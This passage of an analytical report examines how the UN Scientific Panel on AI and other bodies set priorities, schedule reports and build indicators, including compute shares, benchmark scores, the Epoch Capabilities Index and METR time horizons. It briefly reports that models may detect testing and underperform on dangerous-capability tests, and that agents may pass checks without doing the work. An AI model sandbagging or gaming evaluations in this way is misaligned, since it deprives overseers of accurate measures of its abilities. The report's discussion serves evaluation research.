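A week after the Panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it had not explained how it ranked topics. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives far less space to the inequalities and scattered harms that today's systems produce. The researchers observe that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the Panel judged it important or because of who sits on the Panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the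 criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the idea.

The complaint about emphasis is only partly fair. The Panel sets out eight cross-cutting findings before its seven domains. Three concern the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries or the unequal spread of its benefits, and two more concern the erosion of shared facts and harm to human rights, including children's. In the executive summary, abuse images, deaths linked to flattering chatbots and misleading content all come before catastrophic risk. But the first of the eight findings is about frontier systems, under a heading about capabilities advancing faster than measurement, and the public launch had a similar emphasis. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported Yoshua Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His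 co-chair Maria Ressa spoke mainly about the gains that humanity may fail to realise.

The critics are right about method. The Panel says it aims to cover only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it doesn't explain what makes an issue pressing, who decided, or which issues were narrowly left out. It also relies partly on developers' own figures, which makes it more important to state a method for weighing evidence.

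The Panel could reply that it never claimed to be comprehensive, that it had four months, and that it was writing for governments facing what it calls an *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late. This dilemma is a substantial reason to rank some risks higher than the current evidence alone would justify. A body that waited for a harm to be well documented before giving it prominence would run the same risk of being late as the governments it advises. In the worked example, the dilemma is an argument for setting *w* low, at least for irreversible harms.

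It doesn't settle which uncertain harms should get higher priority, though. The Panel admits that researchers poorly understand how people's individual interactions with AI add up to effects on civic life and social cohesion, and that existing studies capture snapshots rather than how these effects accumulate. Those effects could also become clear too late. Ranking loss of control above them needs a further argument, for example that it would be more severe or harder to reverse. The Panel may well have one, and many of its members probably think so, but it hasn't published it. Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to explain how it assesses evidence, selects priorities and makes decisions when members disagree. A couple of pages on how it selects priorities would answer most of this criticism, and the comprehensive report due in 2027 is the natural place for them.

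### How often to report

Priorities also depend on the calendar, because a finding that arrives after a decision can't influence it. Dates are hard to fix when governments control the schedule. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and three years later its members still had not agreed when to publish its three main reports. Their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row that ended without agreement on the dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They disagree about whether to finish the reports in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's formal review of progress on climate change, which ends at a summit in late 2028.

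UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* reports that nearly 120 of the 664 IPCC authors argued in an open letter that an assessment published after the decisions it is meant to inform cannot serve its purpose. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya resist the faster schedule, saying that rigour, the burden on reviewers and the participation of scientists from developing countries require more time. Another objection is that timing the science to suit a negotiation politicises it. Some governments may also prefer to negotiate without a new report on cutting emissions, but the concern about participation is real, because scientists and ministries with fewer staff find it harder to review long drafts quickly.

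A faster IPCC timetable would have helped the stocktake less than the dispute suggests. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables discussed in Addis Ababa. Under all four, only the first report, on the physical science, would appear before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. The fastest would deliver the report on emissions cuts that September, in time for the ministers but not for the technical work. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore the following March (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

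AI assessors can't work on that timescale. If the length of software task that AI agents can finish doubles every four to seven months, as the study the UN Panel cites suggests, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. Over a five-year cycle it would grow more than 300-fold, if such a trend could last that long. Both AI bodies have therefore settled on roughly annual reports. A yearly report gets less review, however, and leaves its writers little time to reconsider inherited priorities before the next edition is due.

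The UN Panel's schedule is also tied to a political meeting. The Panel published its first report days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, so the Panel has about ten months between reports, not twelve, if the comprehensive report is to inform that meeting. Tucker and colleagues count this as a limit on the Panel's independence, since it doesn't control the calendar. The limit is milder than the IPCC's, because governments can set the date of the Dialogue but can't hold up the Panel's report by refusing to agree a timetable.

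Shorter publications can fill the gaps between editions. The Safety Report had two updates in late 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The UN Panel plans to update its assessment through the year and to publish thematic briefs as developments arise. It posts new versions of a brief at the same web address and lists earlier versions below, so readers can check what changed. This record matters more for a brief than for a yearly report, because the Panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version".

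### The first thematic brief

In its July report, the Panel named three subjects for briefs: AI and the environment, child safety, and governance instruments and how well they work. It also mentioned possible briefs on sectors such as the courts and financial markets. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026 after that summer's breach of Hugging Face, was about the risk of losing human control, which was not on the list. The Panel had left room for other subjects with the words "including but not limited to", but it did not explain in the press release or on the brief's web page why it covered this one before the three it had named.

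There are good reasons to react to an event like this. The mandate allows briefs so that the Panel can respond between reports. An incident also eases the evidence dilemma by providing early observations of a risk that researchers had mostly studied in laboratories. Here the Panel could draw on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. Briefs on two of the Panel's three listed subjects, the environment and governance instruments, would have had less to report, because both appear in its list of evidence gaps. Governments were also paying attention. The brief came out as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, in a week when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. A careful account from scientists with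 no product to defend was probably more useful that week than it would have been a year later.

One argument against setting the agenda by incidents is that a panel will keep postponing problems that build up gradually, such as energy use and children's reliance on chatbots, because no single event makes them news. Companies also know about many incidents first and decide how much to disclose. Their disclosures would therefore influence the panel's choice of topics, and the panel may end up focusing most on the firms that are most open.

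The Panel also has to choose which topic to draw from an event. It acknowledged that the incident's immediate lesson was about neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it could have written a brief about that. It chose the explanation it considered more serious, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, sees the recent safety incidents mainly as engineering failures, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). He gave that as his reason for not signing an October letter from 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, which called for a body to set containment standards for the whole industry. Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, signed as an individual, and the brief contains no recommendations. But he was campaigning on the brief's subject within weeks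 of its release, which makes it harder to dispel the suspicion that the Panel's membership determines its priorities.

The choice also looks weak on coverage by other bodies, because the Safety Report already deals with loss of control and METR had already investigated the incident. It scores much better on severity and the need for joint action. A body that had published its weights for the criteria could have shown how it traded them off.

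At the end of September the Panel's website listed no other brief. The climate summit in Türkiye in November would have been a good moment for the brief on the environment. An initiative led by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil used the summit to call on AI companies to disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints, but the warning it took from the Panel, allAfrica reports, was that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. Unlike incidents, summits are scheduled years ahead, so the Panel could time its listed briefs for them. It could also publish in advance the conditions under which an incident may displace a brief, for instance that the incident yields new evidence on a topic already ranked high and that governments face a decision on that topic within months.

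## Testing a candidate indicator

A body that reports on a topic usually wants a number for it. The UN Panel chose computing power to measure the concentration of AI. It reports that the United States hosts 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. A cluster, or AI supercomputer, is a large group of specialised chips that work together on one site. These shares are easy to quote, so they are a good example to test.

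### From a question to a published number

Getting from a question to a number takes seven steps, shown here for computing power.

1. Name the concept. "AI power" is too vague to measure. "The computing capacity a country's organisations could use to train advanced AI models" is specific enough that a figure could turn out to be wrong about it.
2. Split the concept into parts. Computing capacity has a size, a place where the chips stand, an owner and a user.
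3. Choose something observable for each part. Nobody can walk through every data centre, so researchers rely on traces such as company announcements, chip makers' sales and customs records.
4. Define the unit and the method. This means choosing between, say, operations per second and electrical power, setting the smallest cluster that counts, and fixing a date.
5. Collect the data in the same way for every country.
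6. Check the result against a source that someone produced by another route, and estimate what the data missed.
7. Publish the number with its date, its coverage and the conclusions it can't support.

Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, show how a body can draw candidate indicators from those governments already use. For Brazil, they began with 56 indicators from a research centre linked to the science ministry and looked for them in the AI strategies of a dozen other countries. They added indicators that stood out in the most quantitative strategies, and ended with 30 that Brazil could feasibly collect. They then matched these to the themes of Brazil's strategy and found themes that nobody was measuring. Their method favours what many governments already track, so it is probably better at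 finding practical indicators than at finding neglected problems.

The second step matters because a measure of one stage in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's chain can't substitute for a measure of the next. The chain runs from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes, and progress can stall between any two stages. A country can host a large cluster that its own university researchers can't afford to rent. A school can have AI tools that its teachers don't use. In 2024 about a third of teachers reported using AI, and those who didn't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. A few big banks can adopt AI while the small firms around them don't. Even wide use may not raise output for a long time. Electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric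 motors. A country's share of computing power is evidence about the first of the five stages, so a minister shouldn't read it as a forecast of growth.

### Eight tests

| Test | Question to answer before publishing |
|---|---|
| Validity | Does the number capture the thing its name promises? |
| Reliability | Would another team, or the same team a month later, get about the same result? |
| Coverage | How much of the world do the data include, and who is missing? |
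| Provenance | Who produced the figure, by what method, and with what interest in the result? |
| Comparability | Does the number mean the same in every country and every year? |
| Resistance to gaming | Could someone improve the number without changing the thing it measures? |
| Cost | Can the body afford to repeat the work for each edition? |
| Usefulness | Which decision would change if the number changed? |

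Few indicators pass all eight tests. A body can often accept poor coverage if it states the gap, but an indicator that fails on validity is hard to fix, because collecting more data only measures the wrong thing more precisely.

An AI benchmark can lose its validity even if nobody changes the test. The Panel points out that a model may have memorised the answers during training, so its score partly reflects recall and may not carry over to similar questions. Memorisation inflates scores, and some evaluators now keep their questions private to prevent it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions to do so. A low score on such a test could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back, and the score alone can't show which.

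Supercomputing has an older version of the problem. Since 1993 the Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers by how fast they solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers, the precision that scientific simulations need. AI systems mostly run on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. On the Top500's test, Microsoft's Eagle is only about a quarter faster than Japan's Fugaku. With 8-bit numbers, Eagle is nearly seven times faster in theory, because Fugaku has no chips built for low precision. The ranking is therefore misleading for AI systems such as chatbots, though it is reasonable for weather models.

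### What the 75% counts

That mismatch is one reason Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built the dataset behind the Panel's figure, which they describe in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They searched public sources for clusters of AI chips and kept any that, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. "The 500 largest" is therefore a loose description. The shares are based on 470 systems, and the threshold for inclusion rose from the equivalent of roughly 35 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2019 to 2,000 in March 2025, so a system that qualified early could stay in the dataset while many larger new ones were excluded.

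Pilz and colleagues count systems by physical location. They note that location settles neither who owns a system nor who has access to it, since many are available through cloud services. Qualifications have been lost as others have repeated the figure. The Panel writes in its chapter on concentration that the computing power was "located" in the United States and that the clusters were the largest "known". Its executive summary drops "known", and a chart caption later in the report describes the United States as hosting close to 75% of global capacity. Pilz and colleagues use a similar phrase in their own conclusion, so the Panel is not solely responsible for the looser wording. MUFG, a bank, writes in a newsletter, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), that the United States "controls" about 75% of the world's frontier AI computing power.

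The number of AI supply chain positions a country holds can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted by where the firm has its headquarters or by where the work takes place. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, counted both ways. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection by itself gives the government control.

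Epoch AI now treats the amount, ownership and use of computing power as separate questions. It reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This figure is close to the Panel's 75% but does not confirm it, because it includes the five companies' chips abroad and leaves out every other American owner. Ownership is also a poor guide to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and counts it under the cloud companies that supply it. In September 2026, Epoch AI added estimates of use for five of the largest developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

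The users don't have to be American either. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. A data centre in Virginia that runs a Chinese model for a customer in Brazil adds to the American 75%.

Even as a measure of hosting, the number has another validity problem, because it adds up the chips' theoretical top speed, which is a better measure for training models than for running finished ones for users. The Nvidia H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but runs models about as well on some tasks, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Pilz and colleagues recommend memory bandwidth, the speed of that movement, as the better measure for running models. An assessment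 of how many people a country's chips could serve would therefore need a different indicator.

### How much the missing systems could change

The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. Pilz and colleagues found about 43% of the H100 chips that Meta reportedly owns, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They found under 4% of the chips Google designs for its own use, which the company has little reason to publicise, and 3% of the chips attributed to the Chinese company ByteDance. The dataset probably covers government systems much better than corporate ones.

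Missing four-fifths of the capacity does no harm to the shares if the same proportion is missing everywhere. If it isn't, a simple correction shows the effect. Divide each country's share in the dataset, *s*, by the fraction of its capacity that the dataset includes, *c*, and rescale so that the results add up to 100%:

true share = (*s* / *c*) ÷ (sum of *s* / *c* over all countries)

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they cover 10 to 20% of Chinese capacity and think their coverage of American capacity is similar. The table shows the two extremes that range allows, assuming 15% coverage for the rest of the world, alongside other ways of counting.

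| Way of counting | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (16-bit operations, March 2025) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| If the dataset includes 10% of US and 20% of Chinese capacity | 84% | 8% | 7% |
| If it includes 20% of US and 10% of Chinese capacity | 63% | 25% | 11% |
| Same systems in H100-equivalents (approximate) | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| Customs and production records since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

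Both extremes are unlikely, and neither changes which country ranks first. China's share is far less certain than America's, since it could be anywhere from a twelfth to a quarter of the world's capacity. That difference matters to an official judging whether export controls work.

The fourth row comes from changing the unit. An H100-equivalent is a chip's 8-bit speed divided by that of the Nvidia H100. Pilz and colleagues give the American total as 850,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese as 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. In 16-bit operations, which they used for the shares, the ratio is under five to one, so the Chinese systems' chips evidently gain less speed from switching to shorter numbers. They write "almost 9 times", which fits neither set of totals, and a check before publication should catch such errors. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to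 put China's share at about 11% in gigawatts. A less efficient chip draws more power for the same work, so a country that depends on such chips has a larger share in gigawatts than in computing speed.

The last row is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a cluster. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Panel's American figure holds up well, but Epoch's share for countries other than these two is nearly twice the Panel's. The difference probably reflects both later dates and the many foreign systems that English and Chinese searches miss, but the published summaries don't show how much each contributes.

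Customs records also have gaps. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst using Malaysian records would miss most of that trade. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its ownership figures exclude smuggled chips.

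An indicator is also less reliable when a few machines make up much of the total. Colossus, the cluster xAI built in Memphis, accounted for over a fifth of the American total in March 2025. If the researchers had missed it, the American share would have been about 70%. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a single addition can shift the distribution significantly.

### Comparability, gaming and cost

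Comparisons across years are less reliable than the share at a single date. In the same dataset, China's share was about 20% at the start of 2019, 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues say they don't know whether the peak was real or an artefact of low coverage, but a reader could easily take these figures as evidence of China's rise and then of the effect of American export controls.

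Compared with estimates from the market research firm IDC, the dataset included about 10% of Chinese capacity in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Over that year, the dataset's Chinese total grew about 3.5-fold, while IDC's grew about 1.7-fold. The dataset's growth factor was about twice IDC's because its coverage had doubled. An assessment body that published China's share each year would need to publish updated coverage figures with it, or it could mistake better coverage for growth in Chinese capacity.

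Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, give one total for several sites, or count server racks, which researchers can't easily convert into chip counts.

Governments and companies have a stronger motive to hide computing capacity than to inflate it. American sanctions often followed announcements of Chinese supercomputers, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500. Cloud companies are also vague about the size of their systems to avoid informing competitors. A government that wanted a better score could attract foreign-owned data centres with cheap electricity. This would raise the share of capacity located in the country, but its own researchers might get no more access.

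Pilz and colleagues' methods were labor-intensive. Their automated searches returned over 20,000 web pages, from which a language model extracted system names and chip counts. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 possible clusters, which the team then checked by hand. Two analysts searched separately in Chinese. A panel of part-time scientists with a small secretariat couldn't do this every year. It can only cite a group that does, so the indicator will depend on that group's continued funding.

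An indicator's usefulness depends on who needs it. Location is the right measure for a ministry planning its electricity grid, since chips draw power where they are installed. A government worried that a foreign supplier could cut it off needs data on ownership, and one that wants to know whether its own firms are falling behind needs data on use. The Panel's figure contains no information about the individual positions of most of the UN's 193 members, because they share the final 10%.

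The age of the data also limits its usefulness. The data end in March 2025, 16 months before the Panel published in July 2026, and the fastest clusters had been doubling in performance every nine months.

The indicator still has value, because the United States leads under every way of counting in the table. The Panel could have published it like this: "In March 2025 roughly three-quarters of the computing power in known large AI clusters was in the United States. The data cover 10 to 20% of world capacity and do not show who owned the clusters or who used them." Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) come close to this standard. Beneath a chart based on Epoch AI's data, they tell readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because, they say, coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. They also leave China out of a second chart, on planned clusters, because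 they had too little information.

### Provenance and the developer-evidence criticism

Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel's warning about developers testing their own models also applies to the Panel's own evidence. They write that its claims about capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", citing benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. In their view, the Panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then use the results without saying how it corrects for that weakness.

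They are right that the Panel gives no such account. But "developer-adjacent" covers evidence of very different quality, as four figures from the Preliminary Report show.

| Figure | Who produced it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 75% of AI developers' new code | Reported from the developers | Very little, since the code is private |
| Best scores on three benchmarks | Epoch AI, from published scores | Scores on public questions, if the model is available |
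| Doubling time of agents' software tasks | METR, which runs the tests itself | The test results, given the same models and tasks |
| Countries' shares of computing power | Outside researchers, largely from owners' announcements | Each announcement, though seldom the chips themselves |

The criticism is strongest for the first figure, a company's count of its own code, and weaker for the third, which comes from METR's tests. The Panel does write that developers are "reportedly" generating that share of code with AI, but readers could easily miss the word.

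It would be better to label each number with its producer, its method and any interest the producer has in the result. The label could be a few words beside the figure, such as "company's own count, unchecked" or "outside test, with access from the developer". Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. A panel could publish a similar database of its figures, so that a delegation could list every number that comes only from a company. Labels take little work, but they don't settle which numbers the report should include.

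An assessment body needs written rules for which evidence it admits. AI develops faster than journals publish, so a body that accepted only peer-reviewed work would have to leave out Epoch AI's web pages and much else that governments ask about. The rules could accept work without peer review on four conditions: the producers publish their data and method, they estimate what they missed, a panel member with no ties to them has tried to reproduce the main result, and the secretariat keeps a copy of the version used. The body would report a company's claim about its own product only as a claim, and would name the company.

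The compute dataset would meet most of these conditions but fall short on publishing the method. Pilz and colleagues withhold how they found the Chinese clusters because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware, but they offer the method on request. A sensible rule would let a panel member inspect it in confidence and say so in the report, since requiring publication would exclude the best available source on China.

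Replication is the next safeguard, and its value depends on how independent the second attempt is. Epoch AI's customs estimate uses different data from the cluster count, but the same organisation maintains both, and two of the leading contributors to the original paper worked there, so a shared assumption could affect both results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two different methods to answer the same question. One article adds up every chip that China could have obtained, and a second, by a different writer, infers the total from the computing power that China's models would need for training and for serving users. A missed shipment would distort only the first estimate. An assessment body's mandate keeps it from doing the research itself, but it could commission pairs of estimates like this for its few most-quoted numbers.

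Outsiders often can't replicate safety tests without the developer's cooperation. It would help if several government institutes agreed on a test, ran it separately on the same model and compared results before any of them published. Where the results differed, the institutes would learn how much the outcome depends on the prompts, the scoring or the language, which a single tester can't see. They would also no longer depend on test data the developer had selected.

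This needs access that companies may refuse. The Panel notes that some methods for detecting dishonesty read a model's internal activity, and that outsiders can assess these methods only if trusted organisations get deeper access to closed models. A government institute in a country whose firms lead the field may be under pressure to find those firms' models safe, so the label on a jointly produced figure should name the participating institutes as well as the developer.

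### Languages and countries

Joint testing could also narrow a gap in language coverage. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Panel reports that AI development and evaluation cover only a small fraction of them. It estimates that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. A safety test in 20 languages covers about 0.3% of all spoken languages and at most 2% of those that developers could include now, but a much larger share of the world's people. Publishing all three percentages would keep anyone from reporting only the most flattering one.

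Models probably perform worse in the untested languages than in the tested ones, so leaving those languages out makes the result look too favorable. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. An average can hide weak results in some languages even when the testing is broad. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in nine widely used languages and 70% in a tenth. The average is about 95%, which looks high, but someone who wants dangerous help can switch to the tenth language. For a safety indicator, the lowest score should appear next to the average.

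Translating an English test isn't enough, because the dangers also differ from place to place. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Safeguards built around other countries' habits may not recognise it. Writing a test for it requires people who know how such scams work, and a joint exercise could bring them in by including an institute or university from the region.

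Countries drop out of the data in similar ways. Economic studies of AI favour rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so a trader in Lagos who writes advertisements with a chatbot probably appears in no survey of business adoption. Indicators based on government documents leave out other places. Pelissari and colleagues had to remove South Africa from their comparison because it had no formal AI strategy, and by the count that the Panel cites, fewer than a third of developing countries have one. A body that publishes a worldwide figure should list the countries with no data and leave their cells blank, because a government would read a zero as evidence that nothing is happening there, when nobody has looked.

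## Measuring what AI systems can do

Governments want to know about inputs, such as a country's share of computing power, but also what AI systems can do and whether that is changing faster than before. Assessors can measure this by the score on a single test, an index that combines many tests, the length of task a system can finish, or a rating against levels of human ability. The charts in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* include the first three.

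### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a system answers correctly. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 four-option questions, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the 2023 models were not far above chance. With so few questions, luck can move a score near 95% by about three points either way, so a model on 96% may be no better than one on 94%.

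A test result depends on the model and the questions, but also on the prompt, the number of attempts and the software through which the model uses tools, all of which testers choose. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, a test of everyday chores involving emails, calendars and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a software environment called Pi but trailed it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38% in Claude Code. An assessment body that published only the model's name and the 56% score would leave out a choice of software that changed the score by 18 points.

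Score gains on different tests are not directly comparable. The UN Panel reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, top scores rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These gains do not show that models improved almost twice as much in mathematics as in general knowledge, because the size of each gain depends on how many questions of each difficulty the test includes.

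Benchmarks also suffer from *contamination*, the memorising of test answers during training. It doesn't require any intent to cheat. Researchers publish a benchmark, people discuss its questions online, and developers collect those pages along with the rest of the web. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and solves the others at a rate *r*, its score is

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

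A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of a test's questions and can solve 60% of the rest scores 68%. A model that has memorised none and solves 65% ranks lower, although it is better at solving problems it hasn't seen.

Outsiders seldom know *m*, because developers rarely publish their training data. They can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls, though a fall may only mean that the new questions are harder. If evaluators keep the questions private, other researchers can't check whether the questions are any good. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report contamination across widely used tests and recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month or generate them when the test runs. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, which the human researchers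 checked and revised.)

Even a clean score is an average, and *AI Measurement Science* points out that average accuracy gives little information about why a model succeeds or how its abilities will carry over to other tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing the best models within about two years, so no single test can show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models released between them share some tests with each. Epoch AI uses this overlap to work out how hard the tests are relative to one another.

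Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, multiplying this gap by the slope gives 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97, which corresponds to an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML the same model should score 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates two similar models better, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range.

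A computer program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the recorded scores. It produces a range of plausible values for each, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because results near the extremes carry little information. The program receives no release dates or figures on computing power, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption that newer models are better.

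Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, and a score of 150 means nothing on its own. A rise of 15 points is about three-quarters of the gap between the two models.

The index shares some of its benchmarks' weaknesses. Developers choose which scores to publish, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad. Epoch AI also has some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. The index may therefore understate how far those models trail closed ones. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and its safety researchers helped to write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and has published the code.

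A more basic objection to a single scale is that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no one ordering of difficulty fits both. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the one capability with four skills, which lets a model be strong on some and weak on others. This describes models better, but the results can no longer be plotted as a single line.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that statements about the speed of progress need units of equal size, as a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has them. This objection would apply however many axes a measure had. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from no success to any success would matter far more than a later improvement in the success rate. In his view, scores can rank models but can't show how much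 better one is than another. Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but accepts that the things people care about may not rise in proportion. An assessment body can therefore safely publish the ranking, but a claim that progress is "twice as fast" holds only on the index's own scale.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability in human working time, a unit most readers already understand. Its chart of time horizons has spread widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter. It is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

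METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks without reliable times, experts estimate the length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look at suspicious runs to see whether it passed the check without doing the work. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

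chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the 50% time horizon. For a task of length *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten to twenty.

Half the time is only one possible standard. Solving the same equation for an 80% chance gives

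80% horizon = *h* ÷ 2^(1.386 / *b*)

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2. The flatter the curve, the further the horizon falls. The figures below are METR's estimates at the time of each model's release. The GPT-5 result at 80% comes from tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, and both results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

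| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Steepness *b* these imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.41 |

The time horizon more than doubled between the two models when measured at a 50% success rate, but grew by two minutes at 80%. A newspaper could truthfully report either a large gain or almost none, so an assessment body should always state the success rate it used. The UN Panel's executive summary refers to tasks that leading systems "can accomplish" and its chart caption to tasks that an agent "can complete autonomously", but neither specifies that this means half the time.

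The 50% success rate behind a time horizon is an average across tasks of similar length, and an agent's reliability can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A time horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human times are those of capable newcomers. A professional who knew the project would often need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a day of that professional's work.

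### Measuring the strongest models

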